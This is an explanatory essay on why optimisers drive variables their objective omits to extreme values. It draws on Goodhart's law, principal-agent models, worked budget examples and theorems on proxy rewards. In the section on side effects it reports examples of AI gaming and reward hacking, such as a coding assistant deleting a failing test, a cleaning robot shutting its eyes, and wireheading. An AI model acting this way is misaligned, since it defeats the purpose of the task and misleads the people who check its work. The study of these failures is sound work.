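# Optimisation pressure on unconstrained variables: why learning systems push free parameters to extreme values

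## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Optimisation is the search for settings that make a chosen quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. A satnav optimises when it looks for the quickest road home. In training nearly every modern AI system, a computer optimises by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the system scores well on some task. An objective that people can write down or measure usually covers only part of what they care about. In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a general claim about what happens to the rest.

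Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described a system that optimises over *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very bad. He compared this to the old stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Midas got his wish that whatever he touched would turn to gold, but he had not specified that his food should stay edible, and it turned to gold too.

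Russell was answering an Edge.org essay, *The Myth Of AI*, in which Lanier (2014) argued that talk of machines taking over resembles a religion. Lanier thought any real danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, whoever or whatever controls it. Russell worried about the quality of a machine's decisions, measured against whatever goal its designers gave it. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces the two premises that come before his sentence about variables. The first is that the goal may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. The second is that a capable enough system will prefer to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both help with its task. The sentence about variables needs only the first premise. For example, a satnav that doesn't try to keep itself running can still send lorries past a primary school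 if its objective leaves the school out.

### A robot scored only on speed

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements and scores better the fewer minutes it takes. Five quantities describe each trip: the minutes, the gap the robot leaves when it passes a pedestrian, the jolting of the parcel, the noise of the motor and the colour of the lamp on its mast. Only the time is in the objective, so in Russell's notation *n* is 5 and *k* is 1. The other four are free variables, meaning that the optimiser can affect them but its objective does not include them. Russell's word, "unconstrained", is slightly misleading, because in mathematical optimisation a constraint is a limit that a solution may not break, such as a 6 km/h limit set by a governor on the motor. A variable that is missing from the objective can still have such a limit.

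Suppose the robot's software compares two routes. One takes 12 minutes and passes people at a distance of one metre. The other takes 11 minutes 50 seconds and passes them at 5 centimetres. The second route scores better because it is ten seconds faster and the score doesn't include distance from people. The trip's true value is made up of everything people care about in it, including both prompt delivery and not getting hurt. The time score is a proxy, an objective that stands in for true value because nobody can write down or measure all of it.

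"Extreme" can mean at the edge of what is possible, like a gap of zero, or, more loosely, far outside the usual range, like a gap of 5 centimetres when couriers on foot always left half a metre or more. How far a variable moves may also depend on optimisation pressure, which is how hard the system pursues its objective. Software that picks the best of three million routes applies much more pressure than software that picks the best of three.

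The claim is hedged in two ways. It says "often" because some variables don't affect the score. No lamp colour makes the parcel arrive sooner, so the score gives no reason to change the colour. The second hedge is that harm follows only if people care about the variable that moved. It must also have moved in a direction they dislike. If a robot's quickest route ran along empty back streets, for instance, it would leave pedestrians more room than anyone had asked for.

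Even "often" is open to dispute. According to the Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the claim is likely to be true when the optimiser drives the variables in its objective to unusual values, such as when a robot must arrive as soon as it can. It may not hold when those variables need only reach plausible values, such as when the robot must arrive in about 15 minutes.

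Researchers have built small computer versions of the robot's situation. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent (a program that takes actions) moves around a grid with a box in it and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. *Parenting* (2019) has a similar layout. The fastest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. Going around the box takes slightly longer, so an agent rewarded only for speed learns to push it into the corner.

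### Older versions of the idea

Economists encountered the problem decades before computer scientists did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort into four kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The simplest, the regressional kind, comes from noise. Suppose a proxy equals true value plus a random error, and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. A candidate with a score of 4 then has, on average, a true value of 2 and an error of 2. Picking high scorers still raises true value, but by less than the scores suggest. In the extremal kind, optimisation moves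 the world into a region where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds, and true value can fall. The causal kind arises when an intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises the measure by altering grades, without any learning. The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own goals. The stock example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

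Russell's claim is closest to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, the proxy and the goal will diverge, but Russell also identified where to look for the damage, which is in the quantities that the proxy leaves out.

Management research has plenty of examples. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, observed that people and animals find out what earns a reward and then do it, often "to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, so professors spend their time on research. His clearest example is an insurance company that cancelled a worker's entire annual rise, usually 4 or 5 per cent, after three absences or late arrivals within six months. The company counted each absence once, however long it lasted, so a worker at risk of a third could extend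 the second until the first was more than six months old. The objective included the number of absences but not their length, which left length as a free variable that workers had a reason to increase.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this sort of observation mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at a personal cost *C*, and the employer pays a wage that rises with whatever it can measure. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus *C*. For most of their results, *C* depends only on total effort, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of any other. If a teacher in this model gets a bonus for test scores but nothing for encouraging curiosity or good writing, each hour moved from discussion to test drill raises the bonus and leaves *C* unchanged. The teacher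 therefore cuts the hours of discussion to zero, the lowest possible value.

This forerunner comes closest to proving Russell's claim, though only under its own assumption about costs. It also implies that the bonus on the measurable task should be weaker when the neglected task is harder to measure, and that a flat wage is sometimes best.

The results on flat wages are hard to carry over to machines. With no bonus, the teacher in the model chooses whichever efforts they find least unpleasant. The arrangement works only if those include some decent teaching, because the teacher likes the work or takes some pride in it. Kerr conceded that some employees care about doing their jobs well whatever the reward system. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, went further and defended such pay schemes, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory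 goals. Hoping for B is reasonable when people are already somewhat inclined towards B, but a learning system has such an inclination only if its training put one there.

Philosophers arrived at the idea by thinking about very powerful machines. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year as Russell's comment, Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI reaches the goal its programmers gave it in a way that violates their intentions. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* gives the example of a machine that is asked to make a person smile and does so by manipulating facial nerves. The person's happiness is a free variable because the objective includes only the smile.

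*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes and comments from an online reading group on the book, gives the standard answer to the objection that so clever a machine would know what people meant. The machine would know, but its goal is the smile, and knowing what people meant does not change that goal. One commenter there took Russell's sentence as a mathematical description of perverse instantiation. Another pointed out that the genies of fiction look for ways to trick the person making the wish, while an optimiser does harm only as a side effect of doing exactly what its goal requires. Bostrom's worst cases assume an extraordinarily capable machine, but Russell's sentence does not, and it also applies to the insurance clerks.

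Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described this as an engineering problem. Their main example of a negative side effect is a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room, because the reward covers only the box. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But a room contains many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and painted walls, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. They also expected this disruption to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, and a random change is more likely to spoil that than to improve it.

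Amodei and colleagues distinguished side effects from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. A cleaning robot that loses reward for every mess it sees can shut its eyes, and one that earns reward in proportion to the bleach it uses can pour bleach down the drain. Specification gaming is the broader term for meeting the letter of a stated task but not its intent, whether in training or in use. A coding assistant that is asked to make a failing test pass and deletes the test has gamed its instructions, even though no training is under way. Russell's claim covers both side effects and reward hacks. The robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box, but it damages something incidental to its job. In the case of the cleaning robot that shuts its eyes, the neglected variable is the cleanliness of the office, which was the point of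 the job.

### What counts as a variable in a learning system

An observer can see absences, teaching hours and vases. A learning system also has variables that are not visible in this way, because of how engineers build it.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image, into output numbers, such as steering commands. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or words, and today it is usually a trained neural network. Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. The computer works out how a slight increase in each weight would change the system's error, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. If the error is (*w* − 3)² and the weight *w* is 1, the slope of the error is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises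 by 0.4, to 1.4, and the error drops from 4 to 2.56.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody can write a formula for the reward, so developers train from human feedback instead. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. The reward is therefore a proxy for the raters' judgement, which is itself a proxy for the true value of the answer.

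"Variable" can therefore mean a feature of the world, such as the gap between robot and pedestrian; a feature of the system's behaviour, such as the length of its answers, which anyone can measure from the output alone; or a single weight inside the network. Russell's claim could be true of one and false of another, so each needs its own test. For example, a robot can pass very close to pedestrians even when every weight in its network is small.

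Weights fit the definition of a free variable least well. They don't appear in any reward for fast delivery, but the network computes all its behaviour from them. Most of them therefore affect the score, which is why gradient descent adjusts them.

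## Why would an optimiser move a variable that its objective leaves out?

An optimiser gains nothing by changing a variable that doesn't affect its score, such as the colour of the delivery robot's lamp. This is the obvious objection to Russell's claim, and it is correct in the simplest setting. Suppose a system has to make *x* as large as possible, and *x* and *y* can each be anything from 0 to 10, independently of each other. Separate limits like these are called range constraints in University of Washington course notes. The system sets *x* to 10, and the score is then 10 whatever the value of *y*. Because the score's slope with respect to *y* is zero everywhere, gradient descent leaves *y* at its starting value.

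When the slope is zero, all values of *y* tie for the best score, so the value returned depends on details of the software. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems with straight-line limits, moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed points. It would return (10, 0) or (10, 10), with *y* at one end of its range. Interior-point methods, which approach the answer through the middle of the region, would typically return a *y* near 5. So *y* can end up extreme by accident, but Russell wrote "often", which requires something that repeatedly pushes *y* in the same direction.

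An optimiser moves an omitted variable *y* when *y* is coupled to the score, meaning that a change in *y* changes the score. People easily overlook this condition, as an exchange under the forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* shows. The post's author doubted Russell's claim, and a commenter replied that it follows from optimisation theory. The author then looked for it in *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook, and couldn't find it. No textbook could prove that every omitted variable goes to an extreme, because the two separate ranges are a counterexample. We can use the theory to predict where *y* will go only after specifying how it is coupled to the score.

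### A shared budget

The most common coupling is probably a shared budget of time, money, energy or space. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) gave the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers want advertising revenue, good-quality engagement, varied content and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This cap represents the limits on users' attention and interface space.

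Two of the four are enough to show what happens. Let *x* be advertising revenue and *y* community well-being, neither of them negative, with *x*² + *y*² at most 100. True value is *x* + *y*, but the objective is *x* alone. The site starts at (6, 8), which uses the whole budget because 36 + 64 = 100. From there the system can raise *x* only by giving up some *y*. If it wastes nothing, it passes through these points:

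| *x* | *y* | True value | *y* given up per extra unit of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.75 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.06 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.31 | 7.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | no limit |

At first the trade benefits even people who care about both, since gaining a unit of revenue lowers well-being by only three quarters of a unit. At (7.07, 7.07) the exchange rate reaches one for one, and after that each step loses more well-being than it gains in revenue. The last tenth of a unit of revenue lowers well-being by 1.41 units. The system makes that trade too, because its objective leaves out well-being. If it stopped after a few steps, near *x* = 7, people would be slightly better off than at the start. With enough optimisation pressure it continues to (10, 0), and true value falls to 10.

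The optimiser can't do best while any *y* is left, because it can still trade some *y* for more *x*. At (9.95, 1), for example, cutting *y* to 0.5 frees enough budget to raise *x* to 9.99. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used the same argument to prove a general theorem about any number of omitted attributes.

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the same answer and shows where the pressure comes from. The method puts a price λ on each unit of budget and subtracts the cost from the objective:

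*L* = *x* − λ(*x*² + *y*² − 100)

At the best point, the slope of *L* is zero with respect to both variables:

- for *x*: 1 − 2λ*x* = 0
- for *y*: 0 − 2λ*y* = 0

The first equation means that λ cannot be zero, so the second can hold only if *y* is zero. The budget then gives *x* = 10 and λ = 1/20. In the second equation, the 0 at the front is the weight that the objective gives to *y*, and 2λ*y* is the rate at which increasing *y* would lower the objective by using up budget. Well-being uses budget but adds nothing to the objective, so it falls to its lower bound. If the objective were the true value, *x* + *y*, that 0 would be a 1, and the two equations and the budget would give *x* = *y* = 7.07.

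The multiplier λ is also roughly how much *x* could rise if the limit were raised by one. Raising the limit from 100 to 101 would let *x* rise by about 1/20, from 10 to 10.05.

The University of Toronto's course notes *Optimization* explain geometrically why the method works. Some small move along the constraint curve will improve the score unless the objective rises fastest at right angles to the curve. At (6, 8) the curve slopes, so moving along it can raise *x*, but at (10, 0) it is parallel to the *y* axis and moving along it no longer helps.

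All this depends on a tight budget. From (3, 4), which uses only 25 of the 100 units, the system can raise *x* to 9.17 without changing *y*. A wasteful system might lower *y* anyway, since that doesn't reduce its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also considered an "efficient" robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when it gains by doing so.

Even a weak coupling leads to the same final value of *y*, though it takes more optimisation pressure to get there. Suppose that well-being takes up very little of the budget, so that the limit is *x*² + 0.01*y*² ≤ 100. The best point is still (10, 0), but with *y* at 8, revenue can reach 9.97, and giving up all the well-being would add only 0.03. A system that stops once the possible gains are below 0.1 would leave *y* at 8, while one that continues until no gain remains would take it to zero.

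In a budget based on squares, −3 uses as much as 3, so *y* would stop at zero even if it could go negative. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth used a different budget, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Lowering *y* always frees some of this budget for *x*, so only a lower bound stops *y* from falling. If *y* cannot go below 0, maximising *x* leads to about (4.25, 0). If it can, perhaps because a website can actively harm its community, *y* falls without end, although *x* can never rise above 4.32. By the time *y* reaches −5, true value is −0.68.

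The budget can also be physical matter. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Edge instantiation*, Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. The objective includes the number of smiles but not their size. A kilogram makes 10 faces of 100 grams or 1,000 faces of one gram, so the system would shrink each face to the smallest size that still counts as a smile.

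### Means and measurements

Some variables move without competing for any resource. Suppose the delivery robot has a one-kilometre trip. At 4 km/h the trip takes 15 minutes and the robot breaks one parcel in 100. At 6 km/h the trip takes 10 minutes and the robot breaks five in 100. The robot gains nothing from broken parcels, but the speed that shortens the trip also causes the jolts that break them, so breakage goes up whenever the robot finds a way to go faster.

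This kind of coupling can push a variable in either direction. Moving faster breaks more cups, but it also delivers the soup hotter. The variable need not reach the end of its range. If a governor limits the robot to 6 km/h, breakage stops at five in 100, which is bad but far from the worst possible. There may also be a cheap way to remove the coupling, such as padding the inside of the robot.

A variable can also distort the measurement of *x*. Suppose the designers of a video site want people to watch more, and they record how many hours of video the site's players run. If a video keeps playing for an hour in an empty room, that hour counts too. The designers never meant to include unwatched hours, but each one raises the score as much as a watched hour, and it may be easier to get because nobody is there to stop the video. Optimisation therefore pushes the free variable, the number of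 unwatched hours, upwards. Neth mentions the extreme version, known as wireheading, in which an agent manipulates its own reward signal.

When variables share a budget, *x* does go up and the harm is in what people lose elsewhere, whereas a bad measurement may not improve even *x*. For example, the video site's recorded viewing could double while people watched less. A better measurement, such as one that checks whether anybody is there, would remove the incentive to play videos to empty rooms, but it would not help the well-being of a community that competes with advertising for space on the page.

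### Corners, curves and stopping early

In the example with squares, each further unit of *x* requires giving up more *y* than the last. With a straight-line budget such as *x* + *y* ≤ 10, each unit of *x* always takes the place of one unit of *y*. If the first trade is worth making, so are all the others, and the system goes straight to the corner at (10, 0). The teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's model likewise gave up class discussion entirely, because each hour of drill always took one hour from discussion.

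A linear programme is a problem with a linear objective and linear limits. Its allowed region has flat sides, like a cut gemstone. From any point inside, the optimiser can move in the direction that raises the score until it meets a side. It can then slide along that side to an edge, and along the edge to a corner, without lowering the score. So in a region of limited size, at least one corner has the best possible score.

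Other points may tie with a corner for the top score, and a corner does not always put every variable at an extreme value. Suppose we add the limit *x* ≤ 6. The corners are now (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 10). Every point on the edge from (6, 0) to (6, 4) has the top score of 6, so *y* can keep any value up to 4. At the corner (6, 4), *y* is 4, which is not extreme for a variable that can range from 0 to 10.

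Including *y* in the objective also helps less when the budget has flat sides. If the objective is *x* + 0.5*y* and the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 10, the system still goes to (10, 0), because each unit of budget adds a whole point when used for *x* and only half a point when used for *y*. With the curved budget, the same objective would leave *y* at 4.47. However, a curved budget doesn't guarantee that *y* stays above zero. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent sacrifices satisfaction completely because it trades one for the other at the wrong rate.

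Akin's eighth law of spacecraft design seems to contradict this. It holds that the optimum in nature is almost always in the middle, and that people should distrust claims that it is at an extreme. Cook points out in *Akin’s eighth law of spacecraft design says* that linear programming implies the opposite. Cook attributes the difference to nature being only roughly linear, and adds that a model that puts the optimum at an extreme may be unrealistic in some way. One commenter suspected a selection effect, since problems whose answer is obviously at an extreme are too boring to remember.

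But the law mostly describes problems in which the designer has included both sides of the trade-off. A spacecraft engineer choosing the thickness of a wall wants it to be light but also strong enough not to burst. In the website example, the curved budget puts the best point in the middle, at (7.07, 7.07), when the objective includes both variables, but it doesn't keep *y* away from zero when the objective leaves *y* out.

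An optimiser may choose a moderate value for a variable its objective leaves out if that variable helps the objective up to a point. Suppose a website's daily profit is 400 + 4*h* − 0.05*h*² pounds, where *h* is the hours its moderators work. Some moderation raises profit because advertisers avoid abusive pages, but beyond 40 hours each extra hour adds more in wages than in advertising revenue. Profit is £400 with no moderation, £480 at 40 hours and £460 at 60. A system that maximises profit will therefore choose 40 hours. The users might have wanted 60, but they are much better off than they would be with no moderation.

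The optimiser may also have no reason to go on to the edge. Suppose the objective for the original website is only that *x* should reach 8, with nothing extra for going higher. From (6, 8) the system can move to (8, 6) and stop, where true value is still 14. But (8, 0) satisfies the objective equally well, and true value there is only 8. *Edge instantiation* makes the general point that such a target permits the normal solution without ruling out the extreme one. If some other part of the software breaks the tie, for instance by picking the plan that uses the least disk space, it may happen to choose the extreme. The example also assumes that the system can be sure of reaching 8. If it can't, the pressure towards the extreme can return.

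### What counts as extreme

*AGI is likely to be cautious* also objects that "extreme values" is not well defined. This objection is fair if "extreme" means far from usual, but less fair if it means at the edge of what is possible.

Suppose a governor limits the robot to 12 km/h and the robot always travels at that speed, the highest it can reach. If we record minutes per kilometre instead, the robot takes 5, which is the lowest possible value, so it is at the limit on either scale.

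How far a value is from the usual can depend on how the variable is expressed. Suppose three couriers walk at 4, 5 and 6 km/h and a robot travels at 12 km/h. The couriers' average speed is 5 km/h and their standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically spread around the average, is 1, so the robot is seven standard deviations above average. In minutes per kilometre, the couriers take 15, 12 and 10, with an average of 12.3 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The robot takes 5 minutes, which is slightly less than three standard deviations from the average. The distance shrinks because converting speed to time per kilometre squeezes the high speeds together. Converting kilometres to miles would not change the number of standard deviations, because it multiplies every speed by the same number.

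Both scales are valid, so the choice has to depend on what people care about. If they worry about collisions, impact energy may be better than either. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot at 12 km/h hits with nearly six times the energy of the same robot at 5 km/h.

Whether an omitted variable is at its limit depends on which variables we choose to list. At (10, 0), community well-being is as low as it can go. But we could also describe the same outcome by revenue and the total of revenue and well-being. The omitted variable is then the total, which is 10 and far from either end of its possible range of 0 to 14.14. The website and its users are in the same position under both descriptions, and the total has still fallen from 14 to 10.

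## How often does an incomplete objective do harm, and how much?

People can be better off overall even when an omitted variable falls to zero, if they gain enough elsewhere. To work out when they end up worse off, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a general model, of which the recommendation website is one example. In this model, the world has *L* attributes, or features people care about. More of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Every attribute uses some of a shared resource and has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy covers only *J* of the *L* attributes, and a robot changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go.

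The model does not specify how the robot picks its steps, so the results hold for any optimisation method. According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. The proof generalises the example of the website trading well-being for revenue. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the world would not yet have settled.

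True value appears nowhere in this proof. We therefore know where the omitted attributes end up, but not yet whether anybody is worse off.

### A recommender with four attributes

When all four of the website's attributes (revenue, engagement quality, variety and well-being) are counted, the best state within the budget of 100 has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. The proxy is highest with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which gives a true value of 14.14.

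Suppose also that the site starts with plenty of well-being and little revenue, at (2, 4, 4, 8). If the robot always takes the steps that raise the proxy fastest, the site passes through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| 4.40 | 5.91 | 3.02 | 6.04 | 10.32 | 19.38 |
| 6.27 | 7.02 | 1.50 | 3.01 | 13.30 | 17.81 |
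| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True value peaks when the robot has made slightly more than half of its eventual gain on the proxy, so anyone who judged the project at that point would call it a success.

The early improvement happens because revenue starts out scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "sensitivity" to mean the true value people gain from an attribute per unit of resource spent on it. With a budget of squares, sensitivity is inversely proportional to the amount of the attribute already present. At the start, a little of the budget adds four times as much value when spent on revenue (2) as on well-being (8). By the third row, it adds about four times as much when spent on variety (1.50) as on revenue (6.27), but variety isn't in the proxy.

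Whether the final state is a loss depends on where the site began. If it began at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), with a total of 12.85, even completely optimising the same proxy would leave people better off, at 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the site starting with high well-being and variety, and tried every pair of attributes as the proxy. True value ended below its starting level each time.

Adding attributes to the proxy helps, but less each time. When the proxy is the sum of the attributes it includes, the total reaches 10 with one attribute, 14.14 with two, 17.32 with three and 20 with all four. So if the total starts at 18, a proxy that includes three of the four attributes people care about still leaves them slightly worse off.

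### When the loss has no limit

No attribute of the website can go below zero, which limits the damage. Without such a floor, as in Neth's budget, an omitted variable can fall without end. To see how little the proxy gains in return, suppose that true value is *x* + *y*, that the proxy is *x*, and that the limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, where e is about 2.718. The point (0, 0) uses the whole budget, because e⁰ is 1. From there *x* can never rise above 0.69, since e to the power 0.69 is already about 2. But the robot can always get slightly closer to 0.69 by lowering *y*:

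- at *y* = −1, *x* is 0.49 and true value is −0.51
- at *y* = −5, *x* is 0.69 and true value is −4.31
- at *y* = −10, *x* is still 0.69 to two decimal places and true value is −9.31.

Between the last two points, people lose five units of *y* and the proxy gains about 0.003.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which losses of this kind are certain for every incomplete proxy. One condition is compactness, which means that for any chosen level of true value, the feasible states that are at least that good must fit inside a box of limited size and include their own boundary. A large enough change to the world in any direction therefore makes it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. In the example, neither *x* nor *y* can exceed 0.69. If the chosen level is −5, neither can fall below −5.69 without taking the total below −5, so the acceptable states fit in a box.

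The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, then for any level of true value, however low, there is a floor that makes the robot end up below that level. In the example, a floor of −10 for *y* gives a true value of −9.31, and a floor of −1,000 gives −999.31.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so without compactness some incomplete proxy avoids the harm. Neth gives the example of a budget *x* + *y* ≤ 5 with a true value of *x* + 2*y*. If the proxy is *y*, the robot trades *x* for *y* one for one, and people gain from every trade, with true value rising from 10 at (0, 5) to 15 at (−5, 10). But an incomplete proxy can still do harm in such a world. If the designers had chosen *x* instead, true value would fall from 0 at (10, −5) to −10 at (20, −15).

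Neth has two objections to using Theorem 2 as a general account of harm. First, real floors may be too high for it to apply. With the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, floors at zero and a start at (2, 2), maximising *x* raises true value from 4 to about 4.25. Second, compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If the worst possible true value is 0, every affordable state is better than −1, and the set of those states is unbounded. Yet an incomplete proxy can still do harm in such a world.

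Neth's alternative condition, Balance, concerns the best feasible states. If the best feasible state has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, optimising the proxy cannot reach it, because by Theorem 1 that optimisation leads to a state where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. This argument does not require the minimums to be very low. But it proves only that people end up worse off than they could have been, and they may still end up better off than they started.

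The size of the harm depends mostly on how far the attributes the objective omits can fall. A website's content can at worst lose all its variety, but someone's health or the safety of a power station may fall much further.

### Almost no proxy is safe against every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied whether a proxy in reinforcement learning can be incomplete but harmless, so that raising it never lowers true value. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, one gets more proxy reward and the other gets more true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

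"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the proxy is hackable, meaning that the robot can earn more reward by doing something the owner values less. Cleaning just the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing and is worth 2. If the reward covers both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. Any increase in reward then comes from cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which is worth at least as much as the robot could lose by leaving the kitchen dirty.

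This reassuring result no longer holds if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with 60% probability and does nothing else. Its expected reward is 0.6, and it is worth 0.6 to the owner. Another policy cleans the attic with 50% probability and always cleans the kitchen. Its expected reward is 0.5, but it is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a robot can choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, in which case it isn't a simplification, or give every policy the same reward, which makes it useless for training. The exception is when the true reward is itself the same for every policy, because then any proxy is unhackable.

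We can see why by treating policies as points in space, where a policy's coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Its expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action, so it rises at a steady rate in one direction, like height on an evenly sloping hillside. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which they rise fastest. Unless these two directions are identical, some small steps raise the proxy and lower the true reward. For example, if the directions are 10 degrees apart, a small step at 85 degrees to the proxy's direction and 95 degrees to the true reward's has this effect.

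The proof assumes that the robot can take small steps in every direction from at least some policy, so its conclusion need not hold for the robot that never acts at random. That robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms, and the harmful steps fall between them. For any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues showed that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither useless nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. But Skalse plays down this exception in a later Alignment Forum summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, because the proxy may differ from the true reward only by a tiny adjustment. Considering only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy does not help either, since there is still room for small steps among them.

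The proof also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A more important limit is that the definition is so strict. One bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find either of them. The definition also counts policies that do great good but earn little proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which could in principle solve climate change instead, though nobody expects it to. They warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem shows that an incomplete reward can't be certified as completely safe, but not how often training goes wrong.

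### Why true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same picture of policies as points to study the path that training takes. The points fill a solid with flat faces, like the set of allowed solutions in a linear programme, and its corners are policies that never act at random. Training starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the direction of the proxy's arrow until it hits a face. It can't go through the face, so it turns and moves along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward may begin to fall at that turn.

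Suppose the proxy's arrow points straight up and the true reward's arrow leans 45 degrees to the right. Inside the solid, training goes straight up, and each unit of distance raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.71. Training then meets a ceiling that slopes upwards to the left at 20 degrees. Each unit it moves up the ceiling raises the proxy by 0.34 but lowers the true reward by 0.42.

A steeper ceiling, at 60 degrees, would have done no harm, because moving one unit up it raises the proxy by 0.87 and the true reward by 0.26. In this two-dimensional drawing, a ceiling that rises away from the true reward's arrow does harm only if its slope is smaller than the angle between the two arrows. Fewer ceilings therefore do harm when the proxy is close to the true reward.

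Training may hit many faces, turning at each, before it reaches the proxy's best corner. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy never rises faster after a turn than before it if training takes the steepest route. In the drawing, the ceilings get flatter, so later turns are more likely to lower the true reward. This explains why the same proxy for the same true reward can work well under light optimisation pressure and badly under heavy pressure.

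### How often true reward fell in experiments

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial worlds. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some of which had a cliff that the agent could slip off. Others were branching trees or random networks of up to 512 situations. For each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies that ranged from very close to the true reward to unrelated to it. They then computed policies for each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure.

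This gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as the pressure increased. Small falls were much more common than large ones. In follow-up tests, falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, as expected from the geometry, and slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to the distant future. The number of situations in the world made no clear difference.

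Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training in time. The designers first estimate the largest possible angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow. They scale the proxy so that it rises by 1 per unit of distance in its own direction, and they stop training once it rises by less than the sine of the estimated angle per unit. For an angle of 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71. Training would therefore stop at the 20-degree ceiling, where the proxy rises by only 0.34 per unit, but continue up the 60-degree ceiling, where it rises by 0.87.

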